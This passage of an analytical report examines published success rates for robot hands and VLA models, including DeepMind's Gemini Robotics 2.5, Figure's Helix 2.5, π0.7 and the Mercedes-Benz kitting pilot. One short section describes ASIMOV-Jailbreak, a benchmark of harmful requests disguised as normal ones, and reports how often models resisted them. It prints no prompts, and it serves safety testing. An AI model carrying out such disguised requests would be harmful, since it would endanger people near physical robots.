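| 50 human examples | 4 |
| 15 human examples plus reinforcement learning in simulation | 10 |

Adding trial and error to the 15 examples clearly helped. Its advantage over using 50 examples is less certain, since the difference between ten successes and four could be luck. The result shows that a robot without touch sensors can screw in a bulb about half the time, at least with one lamp and a model trained for that job.

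Results in simulation can also be misleading. When Wan and colleagues left out the variation they had added to the simulated scenes, the success rate in simulation rose from 74 to 91 percent, but the real robot's successes fell from ten in 20 attempts to four. The model had probably become good at a simulation that was too easy.

The hardware limits how much a robot can practice outside simulation. Lee (2026), in *How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control*, quotes an IEEE Spectrum article describing humanlike robot hands as very fragile or very expensive, and often both. A laboratory is less willing to let a robot fumble a bulb thousands of times if each slip might damage a finger.

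### Why bags are a different problem

Six numbers are enough to describe a rigid bulb's position and orientation. A plastic bag takes many more because its parts can move separately. Folds also hide some of the plastic, so two bags can look the same from above even if one has a loose end trapped underneath. The two bags can then respond differently when the robot pulls on them in the same way.

This also makes it hard for robots to practise with bags in simulation. Wan and colleagues tested only rigid objects and say that deformable ones remain difficult to reconstruct and simulate accurately. A team that wants a robot to learn to tie knots by trial and error therefore needs a much better simulator or has to let the robot practise on many real bags.

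Softness alone doesn't make a task hard. In the T-Rex tests, the best model scored 96 for turning a page, 69 for wiping a plate with a cloth and 66 for putting toothpaste on a brush, all well above its 35 for the bulb. The partial credit differs between tasks, so these scores are only a rough guide to difficulty. Holson's explanation for towels, that the robot can pinch, pull and see roughly what has happened, may also apply here. Sealing a ziplock bag or tying a knot takes more precise finger work, but none of these experiments tested either. The explanation for DeepMind's bag failures is therefore more speculative than the one for the bulb.

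### Brooks's argument and the case for more data

Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in a September 2025 essay that humanoids will not become dexterous by learning from video. He says machine learning succeeded at speech recognition, image labelling and language by using huge amounts of data, which engineers first organised in ways that suited human hearing, sight or language. He argues that there is no comparable tradition for touch. Nobody has a good way to record, store and play back what a hand feels, so a model that learns from video misses much of the information people use.

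The human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks illustrates their importance with an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic had numbed her fingertips, she fumbled several matches and needed about four times as long.

The experiment supports Brooks only in part. The woman eventually lit the match, using her eyes and the feeling in the rest of her hand. Unlike a robot trained on video, she had spent a lifetime learning to handle objects with full sensation. So the experiment shows that touch makes a skilled person much faster, but not whether someone could learn the skill without it.

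Brooks mainly criticizes Figure and Tesla, which train humanoids on video of people at work. Figure argues that a humanoid sees and moves much like a person, so everyday video can teach it directly. Others see the shortage of data as the central problem. In an interview with The Robot Report, Ken Goldberg, one of the T-Rex researchers, described a "100,000-year data gap" between text and physical data.

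Niu and colleagues tested both kinds of training. Some versions of their model learned from 22,889 hours of first-person video, with the recorded arm and hand movements converted into robot movements. Some learned from 100 hours of teleoperated robot data that included touch. All versions then trained on examples of the tasks.

| Earlier training | Bulb score | Average over six tasks |
|---|---|---|
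| None | 5 | 18 |
| Robot data with touch | 9 | 34 |
| Human video | 20 | 45 |
| Both | 35 | 65 |

Human video raised the average by 27 points, more than the robot data did, even though it contained no touch readings. This is a problem for the strongest version of Brooks's view. But combining video and robot data produced the highest score. On the bulb, robot data added four points without video and 15 with it, perhaps because touch is more useful once the model has learned roughly how to move. The model also learned from the robot data how this particular robot moves, so touch doesn't account for the whole gain.

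These results don't support relying on video alone either. Niu and colleagues had about 200 times as many hours of video as of robot data, and the robot data still made a large difference. Figure and Tesla, which have far more resources than a university team, might raise the score further with more video.

The experiments with π0.5 also support Brooks's view that data needs careful preparation, which he credits for the success of speech and image recognition. Raw touch readings added little or made the model worse, but Zhang and colleagues got better results after organising them by position. For simpler jobs, at least, Brooks goes too far in suggesting that humanoids will need better touch sensors than anyone has built. The XHand has 120 sensors per finger, compared with 1,000 receptors in a human fingertip, and it could still fasten nuts almost completely.

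Brooks also thinks that most laboratories are wrong to teach robots to map current sensor readings to the next movement, because people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. T-Rex works a little like this, with a slower plan based on camera images and faster corrections based on touch. When the researchers ran both at the same speed, the average score fell from 65 to 60. Such a small drop is weak evidence for the idea, but the design is a practical way to test it.

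The two sides also disagree about how long progress will take. According to Scientific American, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the problem "a few-years-away problem" in March 2025, while Brooks expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. Profit depends on speed, cost and repairs as well as skill. Hsieh and colleagues' robot took 75 to 124 seconds on average to fasten a nut, depending on the nut's shape, which would be too slow for many factories even if the robot never failed.

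## Tests of Gemini Robotics 2.5 in the laboratory and in car factories

DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026, a little over three months after version 2. To show how much its VLA had improved, DeepMind ran an older model on the same tasks, and the older model failed at some of them every time. News reports call this older model only the "baseline" or the "previous" model. It is probably version 2, the immediate predecessor. If so, the November results add several failures to those DeepMind published in July.

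### Relative gains on more than 200 tasks

The laboratory tests covered more than 200 tasks. 凤凰网 lists several of them, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette. 智东西 reports in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) that success rates rose by 30 to 100 percent, depending on the type of task, and that the robots worked 20 to 30 percent faster.

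These gains are relative to the old success rate. A relative gain of 30 percent multiplies the old rate by 1.3, so 40 percent becomes 52 percent, not 70, and failures fall by one fifth, from 60 to 48 percent. From 75 percent, the same gain gives 97.5 percent and removes nine tenths of the failures. A relative gain by itself therefore doesn't show how reliable the new model is. The Chinese article *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) shortens the range to a gain of up to 100 percent on some tasks, which readers could mistake for a perfect score.

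The range does limit how good the baseline model can have been, because no success rate can exceed 100 percent. A type of task that improved by 30 percent must have started at a success rate of 77 percent or lower (100 / 1.3), and one that doubled, at 50 percent or lower. On average, the baseline model therefore failed at least 23 percent of the time at every type of task, and at least half the time at the type that improved most.

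This reasoning assumes that DeepMind averaged the success rates within each type before comparing the models. If it had instead averaged the relative gains on individual tasks, it would have had to leave out every task on which the baseline scored zero, because a relative gain from zero is undefined.

Luck should matter less in these averages than in the July figures, because even ten trials of each task would add up to more than 2,000 trials per model. But a broad average is less useful for judging whether the robot can do one particular job.

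### Seven tasks, before and after

智东西 gives both models' success rates for seven of the tasks.

| Task | Baseline model | Version 2.5 | Version 2.5's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve pastry with tongs | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% | 7% |
| Take down a hanging mug and put it on a table | 29% | 75% | 25% |
| Untie a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% | 30% |
| Hang up a cardigan | 0% | 62% | 38% |
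| Brush rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% | 48% |
| Fold trousers | 0% | 40% | 60% |

The mug score rose by 159 percent in relative terms and the pastry score by 1,900 percent, while the other five rose from zero, so none of these gains is between 30 and 100 percent. The average over all seven tasks rose from about 5 to 70 percent. Most tasks outside these seven must have improved far less, because otherwise the gains for whole types of task would be much larger.

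Both sets of figures can be right. If a type contained ten tasks, and one went from 0 to 70 percent while the other nine went from 60 to 75, the average would rise from 54 to 74.5 percent, a relative gain of only 38 percent. The seven published pairs therefore probably show some of the largest gains in the set, and they cover less than 4 percent of it.

Even among these examples, version 2.5 is far from reliable on several tasks. It fails at folding trousers more often than it succeeds, although 智东西 lists folding clothes first among the everyday jobs the model can learn. It succeeds about half the time with a brush and dustpan.

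智东西 also doesn't say which robot did each task. Version 2.5 can control both Apollo 2 with SharpaWave hands and the Franka Duo with two-fingered grippers. A gripper could squeeze a pair of tongs or push down a lid, so the improvements may have little to do with five-fingered hands. The seven results don't show whether those hands are still less reliable than grippers.

The rounded scores suggest a minimum number of trials for each task. If DeepMind tested both models on the mug the same number of times and counted only complete successes, scores of 29 and 75 percent require at least 24 trials per model, with 7 and 18 successes. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a difference that large less than 1 percent of the time. By the same reasoning, the dustpan score requires at least 21 trials and the baseline's pastry score at least 19. The trousers scores could come from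 as few as five trials per model, which would make the rise from zero to 40 percent weak evidence of improvement.

### What a score of zero means

A robot can score zero because its hardware can't do the task, the model is too imprecise, or the model never practised the task. Lack of practice seems the best explanation for most of these zeros. In July, version 2 tied a trash bag 44 percent of the time. Undoing a bow should be easier, since it may take only a steady pull on one end of the ribbon. The same model used grippers to insert parts into tight openings almost 90 percent of the time, so it probably had enough precision to close a toolbox.

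Engadget reported that DeepMind had trained version 2 on the tasks in the video, and DeepMind had probably done the same for the tasks in its July charts. The news reports don't say whether the November baseline and version 2.5 learned from the same examples of the new tasks. If they did, the improvement comes from the model's design or from the rest of its training. If the baseline had no examples and version 2.5 had many, much of the improvement comes from the examples.

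Assuming version 2 was the baseline, either it had trained on these tasks and learned almost nothing, or it hadn't and its general abilities didn't carry over to five fairly ordinary household jobs, even though Google DeepMind says on its product page that the model can complete tasks without having trained on them.

Version 2.5 now closes toolboxes 93 percent of the time, so a company that wants a robot for that task hardly needs to know why it improved. The reason is important for a company whose task is outside DeepMind's set of 200. If the gains depend on examples of each task, that company should expect to record its own, and its robot's success rate might start near zero. DeepMind could clarify this by giving both models the same number of new examples and testing them on a task that neither had practised.

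### The dustpan, the light bulb and the bags

The dustpan task is the only one named in both the July charts and the November pairs, and its scores are inconsistent. humanoid.guide copied a July success rate of 32 percent for version 2 on Apollo 2 with SharpaWave hands, while the November baseline scored zero.

If DeepMind ran 25 trials each time, the robot succeeded eight times in one test and never in the other. With the same model and setup, chance would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in 200 such pairs of tests, so something else probably changed. The November test may have used the Franka Duo, or a brush and rubbish new to version 2. The July task, labelled only "dustpan", may not have involved sweeping. The baseline could also be a general model without the training version 2 received for its July tests.

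For the same reasons, July's 32 percent and November's 52 percent don't establish a gain of 20 points. Even if the two tests were identical, luck could easily account for the difference between 8 and 13 successes in 25 trials each.

None of the news reports gives a November score for screwing in a bulb, tying a trash bag or sealing a ziplock bag, the clearest failures of the July release. DeepMind may have included these tasks among the 200, in which case their scores would be reflected only in the averages. A new score on the bulb test would make it much easier to assess Google DeepMind's claim that version 2.5 reaches human-level dexterity.

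The results for the ribbon tasks are also incomplete. The published pair of success rates is for untying a bow, but 凤凰网 also lists tying one among the tasks DeepMind tested, and no report gives a success rate for that. Untying is probably easier, because the robot doesn't have to form a loop or hold it in place with one hand while the other works. The 70 percent success rate for untying therefore doesn't show how well the robot can tie a bow.

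### A faster robot

The 30 percent speed gain addresses one complaint about version 2, but none of the reports gives a time in seconds, so the robot could still be many times slower than a person. The figure probably refers to an increase in speed, as 智东西 describes it, which would shorten a 100-second job to about 77 seconds. If it refers to a reduction in completion time, the same job would take 70 seconds.

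The comparison also can't include completion times for every task, because the baseline never closed the toolbox and so has no successful run to time. DeepMind must have left such tasks out or used another measure, such as the length of each attempt.

Slower robots are often more reliable because they have more chances to correct themselves. If version 2.5 is both faster and more reliable on the same tasks, DeepMind didn't simply trade one for the other. With 30 percent more successes per attempt and 20 percent more attempts per hour, a robot would complete 56 percent more jobs per hour (1.3 × 1.2). At the top of both ranges, it would complete 2.6 times as many. These figures assume that failed attempts take as long as successful ones and that resetting the scene takes no time.

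### Simulated practice with Gemini 4 Argon

To ease the shortage of robot training data, DeepMind used Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose reasoning model, to build simulations.

Argon uses images of a real scene to build a digital twin, a virtual copy in which a simulated robot can practise. It then generates thousands of different practice runs. For the mug task, these could vary the mug's shape, the hook's height and the table's position. DeepMind trains the VLA on both the simulated data and recordings of real demonstrations. 智东西 reports that this helps the robot adapt faster to unfamiliar scenes and objects.

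Argon also analyzes videos of robots at work and suggests why they failed. DeepMind then tests a remedy in simulation and on a real robot. If Argon attributed a dropped mug to a weak grip when the hand had approached at the wrong angle, a firmer grip wouldn't help, and the test on the real robot would reveal the mistake. DeepMind must therefore have diagnoses for at least some of its robots' failures, but none of the reports breaks the failures down by cause.

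The accounts also don't explain how the simulated robot learns to move. It might copy human demonstrations with small variations, or improve by trial and error. They don't give scores for a version of the model trained without Argon's simulations either, so nobody outside DeepMind can tell how much of the improvement came from the simulations. Most of it could have come from more real demonstrations.

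Simulation should help least with soft objects, which are hard to model accurately. Consistent with this, version 2.5 averaged 57 percent on the three tasks with cloth or ribbon and 80 percent on the other four. But seven selected tasks are too few to establish a pattern, and cloth is also difficult for other reasons. The score on the ribbon bow also rose from zero to 70 percent, so either the simulations were good enough or the robot learned the skill mainly from real examples.

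### Obstacles, people and disguised instructions

Version 2.5 has a new mechanism that adjusts the robot's movements during a task to keep it away from physical hazards. According to 智东西, the mechanism raised the rate at which the robot completed tasks safely by 33 percent near obstacles and by 43 percent near people. Its report doesn't give the starting rates or specify whether the gains are relative. If they are, the 43 percent gain could be a rise from 30 to about 43 percent or from 60 to about 86 percent.

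DeepMind also published ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a test of whether someone can trick a robot's AI into doing something dangerous. It contains hundreds of harmful requests disguised as normal ones. ER 2 resisted 82 percent of them, and Argon resisted 99.5 percent. 凤凰网 points out that the higher score belongs to Argon, not to Gemini Robotics 2.5. A factory robot that still used ER 2 as its planner wouldn't automatically gain Argon's higher resistance to these requests.

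### The Mercedes-Benz pilot

DeepMind, Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz also tested Apollo 2 on working production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robot's job was kitting. Cars on the same line can need different parts, so the kits have to follow the order the cars arrive in. In *Google DeepMind presenta Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Abel (2026) reports that Apollo 2 took metal parts from randomly filled bins and sorted them into trays in that order. The planning model, Gemini Robotics ER, tracked the work while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The success rate was 96 percent.

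The parts were loose metal brackets, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). Brackets in a bin lie at all angles and can hide one another or hook together. The robot must find the right kind, lift exactly one and put it in the right place. But a bracket keeps its shape, and there are usually several good ways to hold it. The job doesn't involve starting a screw thread or keeping a loop of plastic open, so the result is not evidence that the robot has improved at handling light bulbs or bags.

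Gasgoo reports that Apollo 2 used dexterous hands but doesn't name them. If they were the SharpaWave hands, the pilot shows that they can do a useful job with few failures, but not that the job needs them, because none of the reports mentions a test with a gripper on the same brackets. The grippers' July score of 78.9 percent for tool kitting isn't a fair baseline for the factory result because the robot and parts were different.

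宋 reports that the robot also had a few weeks of post-training, which Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's co-founder and chief executive, credited with a marked improvement. A factory that installed version 2.5 without this training should expect a lower score, at least at first. A few weeks is still a short time to prepare a humanoid for a new job, if that includes collecting the data.

Cardenas added that performance fell only slightly when the robot moved to the real Mercedes-Benz line. This is encouraging, since Kress-Gazit and colleagues' shirt-folding model stopped working after someone reorganised the lab. But Cardenas sells the robot, and the report contains no scores from before and after the move. The conditions before the move may also have closely copied the factory, which would make a small drop less impressive.

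### Ninety-six percent of what?

The reports don't specify whether the robot placed 96 percent of the brackets correctly or completed 96 percent of the kits. If the figure is per bracket and each placement is independent, the chance of a perfect kit of ten is 0.96^10, or about 66 percent.

| Parts in a kit | Perfect kits, if 96% is per part | Success rate per part, if 96% is per kit |
|---|---|---|
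| 1 | 96% | 96% |
| 5 | 82% | 99.2% |
| 10 | 66% | 99.6% |
| 20 | 44% | 99.8% |

If a line builds one car a minute and each car needs one kit of ten parts, the robot would have to prepare 480 kits in an eight-hour shift. About 19 would contain a mistake if the 96 percent figure is per kit, and about 161 if it is per part. One worker could perhaps correct 19 kits alongside other duties. With 161, the worker would have to find the faulty kits and fix one about every three minutes.

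The real kits may contain more or fewer than ten parts, and the failures may not be independent. If most failures come from one awkward type of bracket, they will be concentrated in the kits that need it. The share of perfect ten-part kits could then be well above 66 percent at the same 96 percent success rate per part.

Retries could also improve the result. In DeepMind's July tests, ER 2 was right 82.4 percent of the time when judging from video whether a task was done. If the factory planner caught that share of failed placements, and a second try also worked 96 percent of the time, the robot would get 99.2 percent of parts and 92 percent of ten-part kits right. This estimate leaves out false alarms, which could make the robot add a second bracket where one was already in place. The 96 percent may already include retries, in which case further retries would help less.

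The number of trials is missing, which adds more uncertainty. With 24 successes in 25 trials, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate is 80 to 99 percent. If each trial was a single part, the share of perfect ten-part kits could be anywhere from about 11 to 93 percent. With 960 successes in 1,000 trials, it would be between about 57 and 74 percent. Two plants took part, and an average of 96 percent could combine a good result at one with a weaker result at the other.

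### What a production line needs

DeepMind did not disclose how long the task took or how fast the line was moving, according to 凤凰网. Without these figures, it is impossible to tell whether the robot kept up with production. A robot that needs two minutes for a kit can't supply a line that uses one every minute, even if it never makes a mistake. Mercedes-Benz could use two robots, but each kit would then cost more than if one robot could keep up.

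The reports also don't mention how often people intervened. 凤凰网 describes the robot as working autonomously, so presumably nobody was steering it, but a worker could still have untangled brackets, refilled a bin or restarted the robot after it got stuck. A robot that fails 4 percent of the time is much more useful if it recovers by itself than if a person has to help each time.

In *Skill count hides the reliability gap in robotics*, a blog post on the release, the engineer O’Shei (2026) argues that factories care much less about how many skills a model has than about whether it can repeat one of them for "thousands of consecutive cycles without an unhandled error or a manual reset". At a success rate of 96 percent per cycle, the robot would fail once in every 25 cycles on average and have less than a 2 percent chance of completing 100 in a row. To have an even chance of completing 1,000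 in a row, it could fail only about once in 1,400 cycles, a failure rate nearly 60 times lower.

This calculation is too harsh if the robot can correct its own mistakes, because O'Shei counts only unhandled errors. O'Shei also writes that a dropped bracket halts the station and backs up the whole line, but that depends on how the factory organises the work. If the robot prepares trays well before the cars need them, it has time to pick up a dropped bracket, and a worker has time to check the tray. A wrong bracket that nobody notices is worse than a dropped one, because it may end up on a car.

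O'Shei fairly contrasts this with folding cloth, where a pause or missed corner wastes only a little time. But folding isn't easier for the robot. Version 2.5 succeeded in 40 percent of its attempts to fold trousers in the laboratory, compared with 96 percent at the factory task. The factory brackets are rigid, and the robot had weeks of preparation for that one job.

Abel considers a 4 percent failure rate significant on a car line and says a person does the same kitting job with practically no errors. Abel doesn't cite a measured human error rate, and neither do the other reports. People also pick wrong parts, especially when the parts look alike. A week of records of the speed and mistakes of workers at the same bins would give Mercedes-Benz a much better standard for judging the robot than perfection.

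## Results from other robot developers and from independent tests

DeepMind's July figures are hard to judge without comparable figures from a rival. In August 2026, Utomo compared DeepMind with Physical Intelligence, Figure, Tesla and Unitree, and claimed that only DeepMind had published such figures. This was roughly right at the time, although Physical Intelligence had published more than Utomo acknowledged. Six weeks later, Figure reported how often its humanoids failed at housework.

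### Physical Intelligence

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the launch page for a VLA released in April, charts results for four jobs: folding T-shirts and shorts, folding the hardest item in a mixed load of laundry, making espresso and folding a flat box into shape. The success rates are on a scale from 0 to 100 percent, so a reader can estimate each failure rate from the height of a bar. Utomo describes these results as relative to a baseline, but that is true only of the speeds, which the company compares with those of specialist models.

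The page also includes a video of a failure. When someone asked the robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it completed only part of the task, after a few false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps.

The paper *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates often above 90 percent for tasks in the training data, and between 60 and 80 percent for new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. All the robots in these tests had parallel grippers.

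In one test, Physical Intelligence compared its π0.7 model with human operators, a comparison that DeepMind's charts lack. The company had recorded people folding shirts with a small two-armed robot, but never with UR5e arms, which are longer and much heavier. π0.7 folded a shirt with the UR5e arms in 80 percent of trials. Ten of the company's most experienced teleoperators, who had never folded a shirt with those arms either, succeeded in 80.6 percent of their trials. Some of the model's failures may therefore be due to the arms, which are hard to control precisely.

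The comparison is imprecise. Each operator had three attempts and no practice, so 80.6 percent reflects beginners' performance on that robot. Practised operators would probably do better. The 80.6 percent figure also can't come from 30 trials, because 24 successes would give 80 percent and 25 would give 83. With 24 successes, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from 63 to 90 percent.

### Figure

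Figure, which makes humanoids, published videos of its January 2026 model but no success rates. *Introducing Helix 02* describes five-fingered hands with a camera in the palm and fingertip sensors that can detect a force of three grams. This hardware should help when the fingers hide an object from the robot's main cameras. In the videos, the robot unscrews a bottle cap, takes a pill out of an organiser, pushes exactly 5 ml from a syringe and picks metal parts out of a cluttered box. Another video shows it unloading and reloading a dishwasher in a continuous four-minute run of 61 actions. The bottle task covers only unscrewing, which was by far the easier direction in DeepMind's light bulb tests.

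Figure released Helix 2.5 on 17 September. To test it, the company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its Figure 03 humanoid tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56 percent, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), which describes the evaluation as blinded.

To pass the tidying test, Figure's robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. Figure gave no partial credit and counted a trial as a failure if a person had to step in for safety.

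Figure calls the test "zero-shot", which usually means that a model has had no examples of a task. Here it means that the homes and objects were new to the model. Figure had trained it on all three chores with examples from other places, according to *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026). Before that, the model had learned from Index, Figure's large collection of recordings of human behaviour. A version without Index, trained on the same examples of the chores, succeeded only 9 percent of the time. The success rate with Index was 522 percent higher, but the robot still failed 44 percent of the time. In *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Salvador (2026) sees "a substantial gap between demonstrations and dependable household work".

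With 420 trials, the 95 percent interval is 52 to 61 percent. That is much narrower than the interval for any of DeepMind's hand tasks, assuming DeepMind ran 25 trials of each. The true interval is somewhat wider, because Figure ran an average of 14 trials per home and a difficult room could cause several of them to fail.

爱范儿 reports that Helix 2.5 matched the success rate the older Helix 02 had reached at a single site where Figure had collected training data. So Helix 02, the model behind the January videos, apparently failed at chores like these more than 40 percent of the time, even at that site. Its success rate on the pill and syringe tasks could be higher or lower.

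Figure's result makes Utomo's claim out of date if it is read as a claim about absolute failure rates. A narrower version may still hold, because the 56 percent combines three chores, none of which needs the fine finger control required to start a screw thread. Of the companies Utomo compared, DeepMind is still the only one known to have published separate success rates for delicate work with five-fingered hands.

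### Other developers and the state of the trash bag task

Tesla has disclosed the least. On an earnings call, chief executive Elon Musk described its Optimus humanoid as the leader among non-Chinese robots, but the company gave no new technical benchmarks, according to Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI Helix 02 shows autonomous dexterity as Optimus claims rise*.

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, collected results from several other companies. DYNA Robotics' DYNA-1 model folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, with a success rate of 99.4 percent and no human intervention. ByteDance's GR-RL threaded shoelaces through eyelets with a success rate of 83 percent, at about a fifth of human speed. Before Helix 2.5, Figure had also published an absolute rate, claiming 95 percent accuracy for an earlier robot that sorted parcels in an uncut one-hour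 video.

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain also found that two robots could do parts of taking out the trash, but neither had shown it could close the bag. Five months later, DeepMind's robot tied a trash bag in 44 percent of attempts. That is poor reliability for a household robot, but it is progress on a step that neither of the earlier robots had demonstrated.

### Why the percentages can't rank the companies

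| Test | Success rate | End effector | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics 2, screw in a bulb | 36% | Five-fingered hand | Not given |
| Helix 2.5, three household chores | 56% | Five-fingered hands | The whole chore, with no safety intervention |
| π0.7, fold a shirt with unfamiliar arms | 80% | Parallel grippers | Full marks, 6 out of 6 |
| DYNA-1, fold napkins for 24 hours | 99.4% | Not given | Not given |

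The order of this table probably reflects the difficulty of the tasks more than the skill of the models. Napkins are flat and look much the same every time. Gemini Robotics 2 might fold them very well after enough practice, and DYNA-1 might never get a bulb into a socket.

Scoring can change a result just as much. If Figure had awarded a point for each toy, a robot that put away 12 of 13 would have scored 92 percent instead of failing. If the success rate for tidying alone was also 56 percent, and the robot's chance of success was the same for each toy, it would have put away about 96 percent of the toys (0.56^(1/13)), including any it needed several tries to pick up. DeepMind's published rate for picking things up from the floor, 45.7 percent, is only about ten points lower than Figure's 56 percent, but the two rates could describe very different levels of reliability.

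Tasks with similar names can also differ. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 on "Take Out Trash", in which the robot removes a bag from a bin, fits a new one and returns the bin to its cupboard. The robot can score up to 12 points, none for tying the bag, so even a perfect score would not show whether it could tie the knot in DeepMind's test.

Some reported percentages measure autonomy rather than success. Physical Intelligence reports that an earlier model, π0.6, packed customer orders for a full shift at "96.4% autonomy" on robots from the company Ultra. This is close to the 96 percent from the Mercedes-Benz pilot, but autonomy usually means the share of work a robot does without human help, so a robot could work autonomously all day and still pack some boxes badly.

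Differences in training are the hardest to correct for, because even a developer may not know exactly what its model was trained on. Physical Intelligence recorded no examples of loading an air fryer. When its researchers searched their data for the source of π0.7's knowledge of air fryers, they found two recordings of a robot closing one and related material in a public dataset. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that having so much training data makes it hard to tell which tasks are new to the model.

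### Tests on shared robots and tasks

Independent tests remove some of these differences by running several models under the same rules. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) relies on a network of volunteer evaluators instead of a fixed set of tasks. The volunteers run pairs of models on a real robot, a single Franka arm, and compare them. By 17 July 2026, the project had collected 10,783 attempts in 3,883 sessions, according to Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026).

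RoboArena converts the comparisons into Elo scores, a type of rating best known from chess. In the standard Elo formula, the chance that model A beats model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A lead of 100 points means that A should win about 64 percent of the time. The rating doesn't show how often either model completes a task, so the leader could be a model that fails at 90 percent of its tasks, if the others fail more.

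*What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, a blog post by a roboticist who once ran a similar competition at Meta, lists Spirit and DreamZero among RoboArena's top models. Spirit, from a Chinese startup, had too few trials for a confident rating. The post also reports that some teams tried to game the system by volunteering to evaluate models but often leaving their assigned evaluations unfinished. A team could raise its own rating by abandoning comparisons its model was losing. RoboArena now marks models with few trials.

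RoboChallenge publishes plain success rates. Wizwand's *Overall Robotic Manipulation on Table30 RoboChallenge* lists three results from February 2026, and newer models may have scored higher since.

| Model | Success rate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DM0 | 37.3% | 49.1 |
| π0.5 | 17.7% | 31.3 |
| π0 | 9.0% | 20.2 |

The rates are consistent with 112, 53 and 27 successes in 300 trials, or ten trials per task if the name Table30 means there were 30 tasks. The best model on the list failed more than 60 percent of the time on the same tasks as its rivals. On this evidence, other developers' models also have low success rates.

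The RoboLab simulation benchmark mostly tests picking up and placing objects. NVIDIA staff run every test themselves, which makes the results harder to manipulate, but NVIDIA also enters its own models. One of them, Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, recently replaced π0.5 in first place, according to the blog post. NVIDIA lists 27 successes in 420 trials for π0 on one group of tasks, 16 in 840 on another and 1 in 220 on a third.

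π0's success rate was 0.5 to 6.4 percent in RoboLab and 9 percent in RoboChallenge. When Zhang and colleagues tested touch sensing, the same base model reached 23 percent without it, after training on their five tasks. Because one model's score can vary this much between tests, a 20-point gap between two companies' own tests is weak evidence of which has the better robot.

The models' ranking seems more stable. π0.5 beat π0 in both RoboChallenge and the touch experiments, and NVIDIA says RoboLab's rankings correlate strongly with RoboArena's. But according to the blog post, no model leads every leaderboard, and nobody really knows which is best.

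### Why Gemini Robotics is missing

No Gemini Robotics model appears in Wizwand's list or among the entries the blog post discusses. DeepMind offers its main VLA only to selected partners, so evaluators can't just download and run it. Physical Intelligence has released code for π0 and π0.5, which is why other laboratories often use these models for comparison. In October, it also began offering its latest models to developers through an online service, according to its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026). Customers can train a model on their own data and run it remotely, though the service is still in beta and has a waitlist.

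Because Physical Intelligence is open with its models, outsiders can publish poor scores for them, such as the 9 percent for π0, without asking the company. These scores are for older models, so they don't confirm what Ai and colleagues report for π0.7.

Secrecy doesn't fully explain DeepMind's absence. According to the blog post, most modern leaderboards don't run an entrant's code on their own computers. A developer could therefore keep its model on its own servers and send only the motor commands. DeepMind already controls a pair of Franka arms, so RoboArena's single arm shouldn't be a serious obstacle either.

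Taking part in RoboArena or RoboLab would leave the main question about the July results open, because both concentrate on picking and placing rather than fine work with five-fingered hands. A good score would help confirm DeepMind's gripper results but would show very little about why the robot fails to screw in a bulb.

### The incentive to publish only videos

The critics who quoted DeepMind's 36 percent figure had no comparable number for Helix 02. Utomo calls this "a bad incentive", since a company can avoid such criticism by releasing only a video. But openness about a robot's limits can also win approval. Utomo quotes a Hacker News commenter who preferred a competitor's openly teleoperated footage because it seemed closer to real deployment.

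Not all developers have followed the incentive. Figure moved from videos in January to a published failure rate in September, and DeepMind's November results included a 60 percent failure rate for folding trousers. Figure faced criticism soon afterwards. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports in its headline that others in the industry said the model couldn't generalise at all. But they were objecting to how Figure interpreted its results, and a company that publishes only videos can face the same objection.

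Customers could weaken the incentive to withhold success rates by treating a missing rate as a bad sign. A company whose robot succeeds 80 percent of the time would then want to publish that figure, so that buyers didn't assume it was 30 percent. The company has no such reason to publish if buyers are satisfied with a good video.

Published failure rates can still make a robot look more capable than it is if the company chooses the tasks. Figure reported a 56 percent success rate for toys, towels and beds, but released only videos for the pill and the syringe, which need much finer finger control. Even if the 56 percent is accurate, it may give too favourable an impression of the hands.

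The Robot Olympics gives some idea of how much this choice matters. Benjie Holson, the roboticist whose criticisms of teleoperation Brooks quotes, proposed this set of tasks, and Physical Intelligence attempted them in December 2025. Its robots averaged about 52 percent, according to Rivière and Denain, well below the rates above 90 percent that π0.7 often achieves on familiar tasks. The gap has other causes too, since the Olympic tests used an older model and most tasks had less than nine hours of training data. Physical Intelligence also says it didn't do everything it could to raise the success rate. A company that writes its own test can easily leave out tasks its robot can't do. Physical Intelligence found that two of Holson's hardest tasks were physically impossible for its robot, although a metal tool would have made one of them possible.
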